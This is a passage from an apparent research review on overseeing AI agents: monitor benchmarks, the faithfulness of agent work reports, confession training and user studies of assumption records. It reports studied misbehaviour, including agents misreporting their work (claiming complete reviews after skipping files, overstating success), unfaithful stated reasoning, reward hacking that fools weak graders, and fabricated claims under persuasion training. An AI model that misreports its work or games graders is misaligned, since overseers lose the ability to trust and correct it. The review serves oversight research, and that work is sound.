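The proposal has not been tested experimentally yet and rests on worked examples and advice from two experienced practitioners. An experiment on a related idea gives reason for caution. As Salerno and colleagues describe it, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on a model to review them, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The written rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which left the decisions until the agent was about to act, and people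 explicitly approved most of the overreach when the agent asked. An "ask" rule is therefore a poor safeguard when the person is likely to approve whatever the agent proposes, though a policy written by a team with time to think might do better than one written by an individual user.

### Having a second model look for consequential choices

A policy can't cover choices that nobody foresaw. Another approach is to have a second model, called a monitor, search the agent's work for choices a person should check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that measures how well models do this for software. It has three test sets of 100 examples each.

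| Test set | What the researchers did | What the monitor has to find |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Deleted 484 conditions from the documents that describe a program, leaving the code unchanged | Behaviour in the code that the document no longer specifies |
| SilentSwap | Made five changes to each program that contradict its document but pass its existing tests | The five changes |
| FeedbackTrace | Took real sessions from SWE-chat and cut each one just before the user objected to something | The choice that the user was about to object to |

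In a typical example, SpecGAP deletes the rule for scoring unanswered questions in a test of AI models, and the choice of rule could reverse the models' ranking. In a SilentSwap example, a program that should accept only exact answers accepts similar ones. In one FeedbackTrace session, which resembles the mailing list case, the agent was cleaning up and deleted saved data the user wanted to keep.

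The monitor can read the raw material or a version that the researchers call an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. For a recorded session, an ordinary program builds the graph without using a language model:

1. It divides the session into pieces of evidence. Each paragraph written by the agent is one piece, and so is each tool call together with its result.
2. It groups the pieces into behaviours, each with a demand from the user, the agent's actions and the agent's response.
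3. It groups the behaviours by task and links tasks that follow or refer to one another.
4. It gives the monitor this arrangement with the original evidence attached.

In the mailing list case, the program would show the manager's request, the query, the delete command and the closing report together. The monitor could then compare what the manager asked for with what the agent did, without searching the rest of the session. For code, the program instead groups conditions, operations and results, and links functions that call each other or share data.

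For each test set, the table gives a score from 0 to 1 with the raw material, then with the graph. The SpecGAP score is an F1 score for finding deleted conditions. The SilentSwap score measures how much the lines the monitor reported overlap with the changed lines. The FeedbackTrace score gives full credit for describing the same choice as the reference answer and half credit for describing part of it. Two other models judged the SpecGAP and FeedbackTrace answers, and the table gives the average of their scores.

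| Monitor | SpecGAP | SilentSwap | FeedbackTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.250 → 0.326 | 0.403 → 0.455 | 0.460 → 0.485 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.513 → 0.508 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.480 → 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.378 → 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 → 0.372 | 0.262 → 0.492 | 0.415 → 0.480 |
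| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 → 0.218 | 0.288 → 0.408 | 0.258 → 0.280 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.420 → 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.560 → 0.708 | 0.443 → 0.518 |

The graph helped most with locating changed code, where every model improved. On the real sessions, it raised the average score only from about 0.42 to 0.47. The best score was 0.518 with the graph and 0.513 without it.

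GLM-5.3's score of 0.518 includes half credit, so it doesn't mean that the model found 52% of the choices. The failure counts imply that it fully described the right choice in 45 of the 100 sessions according to one judge and 34 according to the other. The task was also easier than real monitoring, because the researchers kept only sessions in which they found a single choice worth raising, and they told the monitor that there was one. But the models ran with extended reasoning off or set low, so they could probably do better.

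When Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three monitors on the real sessions, they found that the material each monitor received always included the relevant events. The monitors picked something other than the relevant choice or described it incompletely. This may be partly because what a user will object to depends on preferences that the session doesn't reveal. Monitors also did worse on longer sessions. With the raw material, the share of sessions in which a monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence, averaged across three monitors, fell from 67% for the shortest third of sessions to 42% for the longest third.

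For the manager, false alarms matter as much as misses because they make the list longer. In a separate test, the researchers gave three monitors 50 sessions with a choice worth raising and 50 without, and asked whether each one contained anything to disclose. The figures below are for monitors using the graph.

| Monitor | Alerts when there was a choice worth raising | Alerts when there was none |
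|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alert almost every time, which is little better than always raising one. GLM-5.3 was the most selective, but most of its alerts could still be false in practice. If only one session in ten contained a choice worth raising, then in 1,000 sessions GLM-5.3 would correctly flag 54 of the 100 with such a choice and wrongly flag 144 of the 900 without one. Nearly three quarters of its alerts would waste the overseer's time.

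Sun and colleagues also connected the graph to OpenAI's Codex, which then had to review its own choices at set points, and ran five research tasks once with the review and once without. One task was to choose the best setting for a classifier, but the plan didn't specify whether accuracy or recall (the share of positive cases found) mattered more. Without the review, Codex chose accuracy and explained its assumption afterwards. Accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, but recall fell from 100% to 33%. With the review, Codex asked the user first, and the user also chose accuracy. In another task, without the review, Codex reported an improvement that came from a training set containing altered copies of the validation data. With the review, it found the copies, told the user and kept the original version.

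Five selected tasks with one run each can't show how often such reviews help. Codex also checked for problems like the copied data only just before reporting its results, and a check at that point would be too late to prevent the mailing-list deletion.

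## How accurate is an agent's account of its own choices?

A short list of consequential choices helps the marketing manager only if the entries are true and nothing important is missing. The agent writes most of the entries itself, and its account can fail in three ways.

| Failure | Example | Can the action log expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The report doesn't mention that the table has a "subscribed" column | Only if the missing item left a trace, such as a query that displayed the column |
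| False claim about an action | The report mentions a backup, but the agent never made one | Usually |
| Reason that didn't drive the choice | The agent writes that it deleted records because the instruction said "remove", but it would have deleted them whatever the wording | No |

The log is good for catching false claims about what the agent did, because the surrounding software writes it. It contains nothing about a second meaning of "remove" that never occurred to the agent. It also can't be used to show that a stated reason is false, because a different reason could have led to the same commands and results.

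### What reports leave out

Much of the evidence about real reports comes from the SWE-chat collection. Developers join by installing an open-source tool that records their sessions and links them to the code they save (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, *SWE-chat*, 2026). By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories. Each session includes the agent's messages and tool calls, so researchers can compare the two. The developers are volunteers and early adopters, about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, and abandoned sessions may be missing.

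Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used an earlier release with 5,851 sessions. They had a language model list the claims in each closing message, then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. On average, a closing message referred to 9.4% of the logged actions.

Leaving out most actions is not a fault in itself. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, so a typical report couldn't have covered more than about 7% of the actions under this method. A report that listed every file the agent opened would be as long as the log and no easier to read. The share of actions left out was also only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

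Their other main result is more worrying. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether a report resembles what the agent did or what it had planned to do. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six broad action types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

repair = (steps the report shares with the plan − steps it shares with the log) ÷ steps in the report

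where shared steps must occur in the same order. Suppose the agent plans to read the customer table, write a backup file and run the deletion, but skips the backup. If its report describes all three steps, it shares three with the plan and two with the log, so the repair score is (3 − 2) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. An accurate report of the two actual steps would score zero.

The median score was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). Part of this correlation may come from the method, because the same log determines both how far the agent departed from its plan and how well the report matches its actions. An error in classifying the logged actions would therefore raise both numbers. The result is still a reason to be careful with records written before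 the work, because an agent that departs from its plan partway through may describe the choice it had planned to make.

Counting actions doesn't show whether a report omits anything that matters. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring this with a study called CTXGAP. Agents worked on 37 issues from SWE-bench Verified in four stages, in which they investigated the issue, fixed it, tested the fix and assessed the remaining risks. After each stage, a model extracted facts about the state of the work, including failures, decisions and risks, from the full record and turned them into questions, 4,799 of which were usable. Another call to the model answered the questions using only some of the material.

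| What the reader had | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports so far | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |
| The agent itself, when asked directly | 93.6% |

In one case, an agent working on the web framework Django found that its change could cause a server error for some users who changed their password and then used another device. A reader could answer a question about this risk from the full record but not from the reports.

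Readers of the full record had an advantage because the questions came from it, and some asked for details that no supervisor would want. Xu and colleagues therefore had two models label a sample of 200 questions by whether the answer would matter to a supervisor. On the 125 that both models considered relevant, readers of the reports scored 55.3% and readers of the full record scored 91.4%. This gap is stronger evidence of a reporting problem than the missing actions, because a good report should contain these facts. However, models both judged relevance and did the reading, and nobody tested whether human supervisors missed the same things.

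Two human annotators examined a sample and estimated that more than half of the gap came from things the report mentioned in too little detail. Adding a bare mention of a fact didn't help readers answer questions about it, but adding the evidence for it raised scores by 19 points more than the mention did, although the researchers knew the answers when they wrote these additions. For the mailing list, an entry such as "applied a definition of inactive" would be of little use unless it also gave the twelve-month period and the alternative.

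The agents' 93.6% figure suggests that people could get much of the missing information by asking for it. But the manager can't ask about a "subscribed" column she has never heard of. A fixed form partly solves this because the agent has to answer the same questions every time, including which alternatives it had.

### What reports get wrong

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from randomly chosen SWE-chat sessions against the work that preceded them. One researcher judged the claims and another verified the judgements. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it contradicted the session records or went beyond what those records established. At least one unfaithful claim appeared in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those reports contained two or more. Tang and colleagues' earlier figures for misreporting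 covered only problems that a developer had noticed and objected to, whereas this sample also includes claims that nobody questioned.

To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, the researchers also studied 339 claims from sessions in which a user challenged the agent and the agent admitted the problem. Some claims belong to more than one category.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
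| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong branch |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | It reported 14 unfinished to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | It presented an untested guess about why audio was silent as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | It credited a fix to a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

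Most of these agents had done real work. The one that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, and had omitted only the delivery the user had asked for. Some overstatements also hide a choice about how to interpret the request. In one session, a user wanted a dropdown menu for choosing a domain. The agent changed one form, left plain text boxes elsewhere on the same page, and reported "All changes are in place". It had in effect decided how much of the page the task covered, and its report gave the user no reason to suspect this.

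Agents also claim to have checked things they never looked at. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), twelve models reviewed sets of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. The researchers planted defects in the files, and all the files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. They counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

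| What happened | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read part of every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| It skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| It skipped files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| It skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were therefore misleading, and the rate was above half for every model. When agents admitted the gap, their reviews missed the most defects, but readers at least had a warning to look further. In a separate experiment, requiring agents to delegate work to other agents led to more complete reviews, but it didn't make agents more honest about the incomplete ones.

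These rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary tasks, because Smyth and colleagues chose large, tangled sets of files after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, gave coding agents short instructions in small repositories and found the behaviour much less often. Most of the 14 combinations of model and software never reported a job as done after taking a shortcut, and the worst did so in 2 of 12 runs. Parikh also compared final messages with command logs to find problems such as claims about tests that never ran. Gemini CLI had such a problem in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most agents had none. False claims may be more common in long, tedious work, which overseers are also least likely to check by hand.

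### Reasons that didn't drive the choice

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B because of the hint, a faithful explanation would mention it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to reason mentioned their reliance on such hints less than 20% of the time. Even so, reasoning models are more faithful than other models. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes another problem, in which a model makes a mistake in its written steps but reaches the right answer without mentioning the correction.

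Planted hints are artificial, so *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) looks for the causes of behaviour in ordinary conversations. The researchers' system changes one detail of a prompt, runs the model many times on both versions, and compares how often the behaviour occurs. In one example, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 runs. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which didn't match how the code used them. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 runs, so the names had caused most of the errors.

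In another case, closer to an interpretive choice, a model converting a program to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It did the same with other MATLAB requests but never with two other languages, so the cause seems to have been a habit tied to MATLAB. An agent filling in a "reason" field would probably not mention such a habit.

The same test would work for the mailing list. Someone could run the agent 30 times on a copy of the customer table with the original instruction, and 30 times with "take inactive customers off the mailing list". If it deleted records equally often with both wordings, the word "remove" was not the reason for the deletions. A full investigation with Karvonen and colleagues' system cost about one or two dollars, which is affordable for a consequential choice but not for every log entry.

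An agent may not know its own reasons better than an outsider could. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. Training improved their predictions, but a different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour just as well. This suggests that the models had learned about themselves from examples and had no special access to their own workings, although larger models might differ. Training models to write free-form explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict behaviour, but misled strong ones with confident details that were often wrong.

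*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work from 2025 showing that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, such as working through a long calculation. An agent can issue a delete command without writing a reason, however, so a reason it is required to give is the kind that is easiest to make up. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) also found that models' answers were less faithful to their stated reasoning when the models were less certain of the answer. If the same holds for agents' actions, their stated reasons will be least reliable where the instruction is ambiguous.

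A "reason" field is still worth having, but the manager should read it as a justification, not as a history of the decision. If the agent writes "The table has a 'subscribed' column, and I didn't check for a backup", she can test both statements against the log and use them to decide whether deletion is acceptable. "I deleted the records because the instruction said 'remove'" gives her little useful information, even if it is true. The grounds in an assumption record should therefore be facts and missing checks wherever possible.

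### Tying each claim to a logged result

Yang and colleagues propose that when an agent reports a task as complete, it should state what it checked, under which conditions, and what it hasn't verified. For the mailing list, the agent could replace "The inactive customers won't receive Friday's campaign" with "The database deleted 1,240 records (log entry 9). I haven't checked whether the campaign software uses this list." Readers of the weaker statement would easily see that one step is missing.

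*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system that adds such links without relying on the working agent. Ordinary software copies the messages, tool calls and results from a session. A second agent then groups them into steps and draws links between them, such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can follow these links from a claim in the report back to the original output, but the links are a model's interpretation and can be wrong. The paper gives only worked examples as evidence and does not measure whether the system helps reviewers catch more errors.

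A link also doesn't prove that the evidence is sufficient. The 225 passing tests were real, and a link to them would have made the "Done" look more convincing. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) found that models can report facts correctly and still fail to reach the right verdict. The reverse also happened in one of the experiments, where all 122 verdicts were correct but 16 responses misreported facts.

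Links can reveal omissions only if the reviewer has something to compare the report with. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) argues that a reviewer needs enough evidence for each claim and also a set of items, fixed in advance, to check for anything missing. In the file reviews, that set was the list of files. For the mailing list, it could be a list of customer numbers saved before the deletion. Interpretive choices have no equivalent list, because nobody knows beforehand how many an instruction will require.

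### Having a separate model check the report

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra, guided by their categories of false claims, to compare each claim in a report with the earlier records. They tested it against the same model asked only to find unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
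|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |

These percentages imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed about 60 of them and raised about 40 false alarms. That is accurate enough to help a reviewer, who would see roughly one alarm per report. The true accuracy may be lower because, as the researchers acknowledge, their own labels could share errors with the detector.

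Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had less success with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which they used to judge whether the log supported a claim. They checked 99 of its verdicts by hand and found that the model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human coder found unsupported. They reported the failure and drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts, which sets a good precedent for anyone who installs a checker without testing it and later finds it unreliable.

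A checker of this kind examines what the report contains, so it won't catch a choice the agent left out. AgentMonBench measured the harder task of catching omitted choices, and the monitors it tested fully described the right choice in fewer than half of the sessions.

### Training models to confess

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI has tried training models to report their own failures. After the model answers, it is asked for a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the objectives the answer should have met, with a verdict on each, and any uncertainties, ambiguities or judgement calls. During training, a judge model rewards the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated can admit it without lowering that reward.

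The argument for expecting honest confessions is that honesty should be the easiest way to get the reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with code that only passes the tests, so cheating is more likely to be rewarded. If the model then denies cheating in its confession, the denial might also fool the judge half of the time. But a model that cheated can point to the trick it used, which is easy to verify, so an honest confession should succeed more often than a denial.

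In one experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge to score both the model's answers and its confessions. The task was to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the judge became worse at catching wrong answers as training went on. The accuracy of the confessions still rose to nearly 100%. In tests on other kinds of misbehaviour, training generally made models more likely to admit what they had done, though results varied between tests.

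The confession's section for judgement calls is very close to an assumption record, but the published analysis measured whether models admit misbehaviour, not whether they list all their judgement calls. Barak and colleagues report that models are more likely to miss a failure caused by confusion than an intentional one. This is the main limitation for interpretive choices, since an agent that sees only one meaning of "remove" has nothing to confess. The argument that confessions are easy to verify doesn't help either, because a judge can check an admitted trick but would have to search the whole task to check the statement "there were no ambiguities". A more capable model might also learn which false denials the judge accepts.

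Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may have an advantage over an outside checker because it can draw on the same internal state that produced the answer. They haven't yet tested this, and Karvonen and colleagues' result with small models gives some reason to doubt it. Confessions also come after the work, so for the mailing list, the surrounding software would have to hold the delete command and request a confession before running it.

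### Would rewarding good-looking records make them worse?

Rewarding an agent for its assumption records would probably make them less accurate if whoever gives the reward sees only the record. Nobody appears to have trained agents this way and measured the effect, but experiments on similar tasks suggest it. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models rewarded only for persuading a listener. In one set of games with a stubborn listener, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Yang and colleagues cite a system that learned to predict the results of an agent's actions. The system began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge model without making the predictions more accurate.

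Something like this may already have shaped agents' reports. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by rewarding honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards appearing to finish, but they didn't test this.

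An assumption record would be vulnerable to the same pressure. If graders prefer thorough records, an agent can add plausible alternatives that it never considered, and graders won't be able to disprove them from the action log. If graders penalise only false entries, the agent is safest recording a few harmless choices, such as batch size. A detector doesn't remove the problem, because an agent trained against it may learn to write claims that the detector misses.

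Yang and colleagues suggest scoring an agent's report separately from its work. An evaluator would take one finished task and compare an overstated report, a faithful one and an excessively cautious one. All three should get the same credit for the work, but only the faithful one should get full credit for reporting. To score assumption records this way, the evaluator would also need a list of the agent's actual choices from a source other than the agent. People could compile such lists for a sample of tasks. Extracting them automatically would take less work, but AssumptionMiner's best combination of open models missed about a third of the assumptions, so an agent scored against such a list could omit many of its choices without losing credit.

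## Do records of assumptions improve human oversight?

Even if the mailing-list record is short, accurate and complete, the marketing manager still has to read it, realise that deletion isn't what she wants, and stop the agent. Researchers have begun to test whether such records help people do this, and their results depend partly on what they measure.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, call oversight effective when people can detect wrong or unsuitable outputs and intervene to prevent harm. But an overseer who rejects everything catches every error, and one who approves everything is very fast. A fair test therefore needs several outcomes:

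| Outcome | What to measure | Mailing-list example |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | How many wrong choices the overseer catches | The manager stops the deletion |
| Correct work accepted | How many sound choices she leaves alone | She keeps a cutoff that suits her |
| Time | How long she needs | She finishes before the agent acts |
| Calibrated confidence | Whether she is surer when she is right than when she is wrong | She hesitates over an entry she hasn't understood |
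| Understanding | Whether she can describe what the agent did | She can explain who counted as inactive |

None of the experiments below covers all five.

Studies of oversight need to measure confidence separately from error detection because people can feel confident while missing errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each write six small Python functions with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent delivered code that broke a requirement but passed the available checks. Participants could reread the requirements at any time and knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, yet they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

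The participants who fixed a defect spent nearly twice as long on the task as the others (10.8 minutes against 5.8). Better Python programmers caught more defects, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. No participant had an assumption record, so the experiment illustrates the problem that records would have to solve.

### Reading a list of assumptions afterwards

The most direct test so far is *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026). They ran three studies using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Magentic-UI displays a trace, a running account of the agent's plan and actions, with screenshots.

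In the first study, participants used the ordinary trace. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and only two participants noticed that. Residents pay a different price.

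The second study compared three summaries of an agent's finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a "citation" summary explained the answer in prose with links to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, averaging almost nine minutes, compared with six and a half for each of the others. Each summary was used with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of these differences.

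Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". People who over-rely on explanations commonly check whether an account makes sense but not whether it is true, so they can miss a badly executed step in a sensible plan.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added requirements and assumptions to the ordinary trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows below are calculated from the published averages.

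| Result | Ordinary trace | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after accepting a correct answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

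The new interface didn't help participants catch any more errors. Accuracy rose slightly, but only because participants accepted two correct answers that they had rejected with the ordinary trace. The change in confidence worries me more than the failure to catch more errors.

When people accepted an answer using the ordinary trace, they were noticeably less confident if it was wrong. With the new interface, they were about equally confident whether the answer was right or wrong, so their confidence no longer helped identify errors.

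Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results vary:

g = J × (average with the new interface − average with the ordinary trace) ÷ pooled standard deviation

J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences. For the time to catch an error, the difference is −41 seconds, the pooled standard deviation is about 62 seconds and J is 0.97, which gives an effect size of −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

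| Outcome | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time to catch an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after missing an error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are wide because the sample is small. The true effect on time could be a large saving or a slight delay, and the interface could make people moderately less accurate or much more accurate. Even the confidence result only just excludes zero. It rests on 22 missed errors, which the calculation treats as independent even though the same person missed some of them. The study therefore doesn't establish whether lists of assumptions improve accuracy.

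The green ticks may explain some of the false confidence. The researchers prepared the annotations by hand and deliberately followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met received a tick, as if someone had checked it.

The study's design also left little opportunity for the assumptions to help, because each question had one accepted answer and the participants hadn't chosen the tasks. Three participants disagreed with some of the agent's assumptions and would have changed them in their own work, but the accuracy score couldn't reflect that.

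### Answering questions beforehand

Aporia, an experimental programming assistant, has the person settle choices before the agent writes any code. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, describe how it works:

1. The programmer types a goal, such as restricting who can see the details of papers submitted to a conference.
2. Aporia asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. Each comes with arguments for both answers and links to relevant code.
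3. Each answer goes into a "Decision Bank", a list that the programmer can edit or add to at any time.
4. Aporia writes a set of tests for each decision.
5. When the programmer is ready, an agent writes the code and runs the tests.

The programmer has confirmed each entry in the Decision Bank, so it is no longer a working assumption. In this way, Aporia is meant to leave fewer assumptions to review later.

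Fourteen programmers, six of them professionals, completed one task with Aporia and another with Claude Code. Both tools used the same model. After each 25-minute task, the participants described the rules their software followed, without looking at the code. The researchers then compared these descriptions with what the software did. One participant, for example, wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the software let them open the paper.

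When participants used Claude Code, an average of 12.1% of the rules they described were wrong (roughly 18 of 146), compared with 4.7% when they used Aporia (roughly 7 of 153). These averages give a reduction of about 61%, while the researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for the task and its order, estimates 79%. As described, the model treats each rule as a separate observation. One misunderstanding can make a person wrong about several rules, so the result is probably less certain than it looks.

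Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, and the workload they reported did not differ significantly. With only 14 people, the study could have missed a modest difference. Participants also left fewer rules out of their descriptions (an average of 1.7 with Aporia and 2.6 without it), but this could be due to chance. Omitted rules matter because they include choices the programmer may never have noticed.

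Describing their software made seven participants doubt their work with Claude Code. One realised, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan." Aporia's questions seem to have prompted similar reflection earlier, when changing course was easy, but not always. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them.

The participants rated the Decision Bank most useful, at 4.4 out of 5, and the tests least useful, at 3.3. Eleven of the 14 said they didn't always look at the tests. Kasibatla and colleagues think the bank scored higher because people can skim it. They contrast it with Pail, an earlier system that also asked design questions and identified decisions the model had made on its own. Pail spread this information over four views, and its users struggled with information overload.

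### Editing assumptions and plans

A person can also correct the agent's assumptions during the work. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 18 people who regularly analysed data. It compared three systems that listed their assumptions. Two let participants edit the assumptions directly, one for the whole task and the other step by step. The third worked like an ordinary chatbot, so participants could change its assumptions only by sending another message.

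The researchers chose tasks that the AI always failed without help. In one, it had to find the five best-rated Nivea products, but it overlooked Nivea's sub-brands and didn't clean up the ratings. Participants were responsible for finding such mistakes, and a researcher gave a hint whenever a participant declared a task finished too early.

Participants needed 13 hints with the chatbot, 10 with the whole-task system and 8 with the step-by-step system. These differences could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.61), and completion times didn't differ significantly either. Participants felt more in control with the editable systems and found checking easier. One said that when the assumptions were fixed, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". Editing may therefore encourage criticism, but the study doesn't show that it helps people catch more errors.

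Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, got a similar result with PISTA, a Microsoft Excel agent that pauses after each step, explains what it did and lets the user change it. Sixteen participants compared it with a version that made all its changes at once and then wrote a summary. They completed about half of the required subtasks with either version (53% with PISTA and 50% with the other). With PISTA, they explained more fully what the agent had done and noticed slightly more problems (2.1 per session against 1.75).

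Participants also trusted PISTA more, which isn't necessarily an advantage when half of the work is still wrong. One participant "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking it. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them. Their results suggest that taking part improves people's understanding, but not that it makes the work more correct.

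The largest experiment, reported in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), gives more reason for caution. In it, 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks such as setting an alarm or exchanging money. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. The agent used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than current ones.

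Editing helped with one faulty plan. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. None of the participants who had to accept this plan got a correct result, while 10–13% of those who could edit it did. But participants also made good plans worse. The plan for the alarm task started with a perfect score of 5, and editing lowered the average to between 4.3 and 4.8.

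Being involved in planning didn't help people judge which plans to trust. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, 79–97% trusted the faulty ones, depending on the task and group, and those who could edit did no better overall. Taking part in both planning and execution also increased mental workload.

Approving individual actions made a clear difference in only one task. When the agent planned a trip to Japan, it often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People succeeded in 22–23% of cases when they could reject that choice, and in 3–6% when they couldn't. In this task, the mistake was visible when the person could correct it.

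### What developers do at work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents in their jobs. The developers set limits for an agent in advance, planned with it and reviewed its finished work, but they rarely watched it while it was running. To save time when reviewing, they relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done.
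- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and explanations for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

An assumption record written with the plan could make the first shortcut more dangerous, because the agent may later depart from both.

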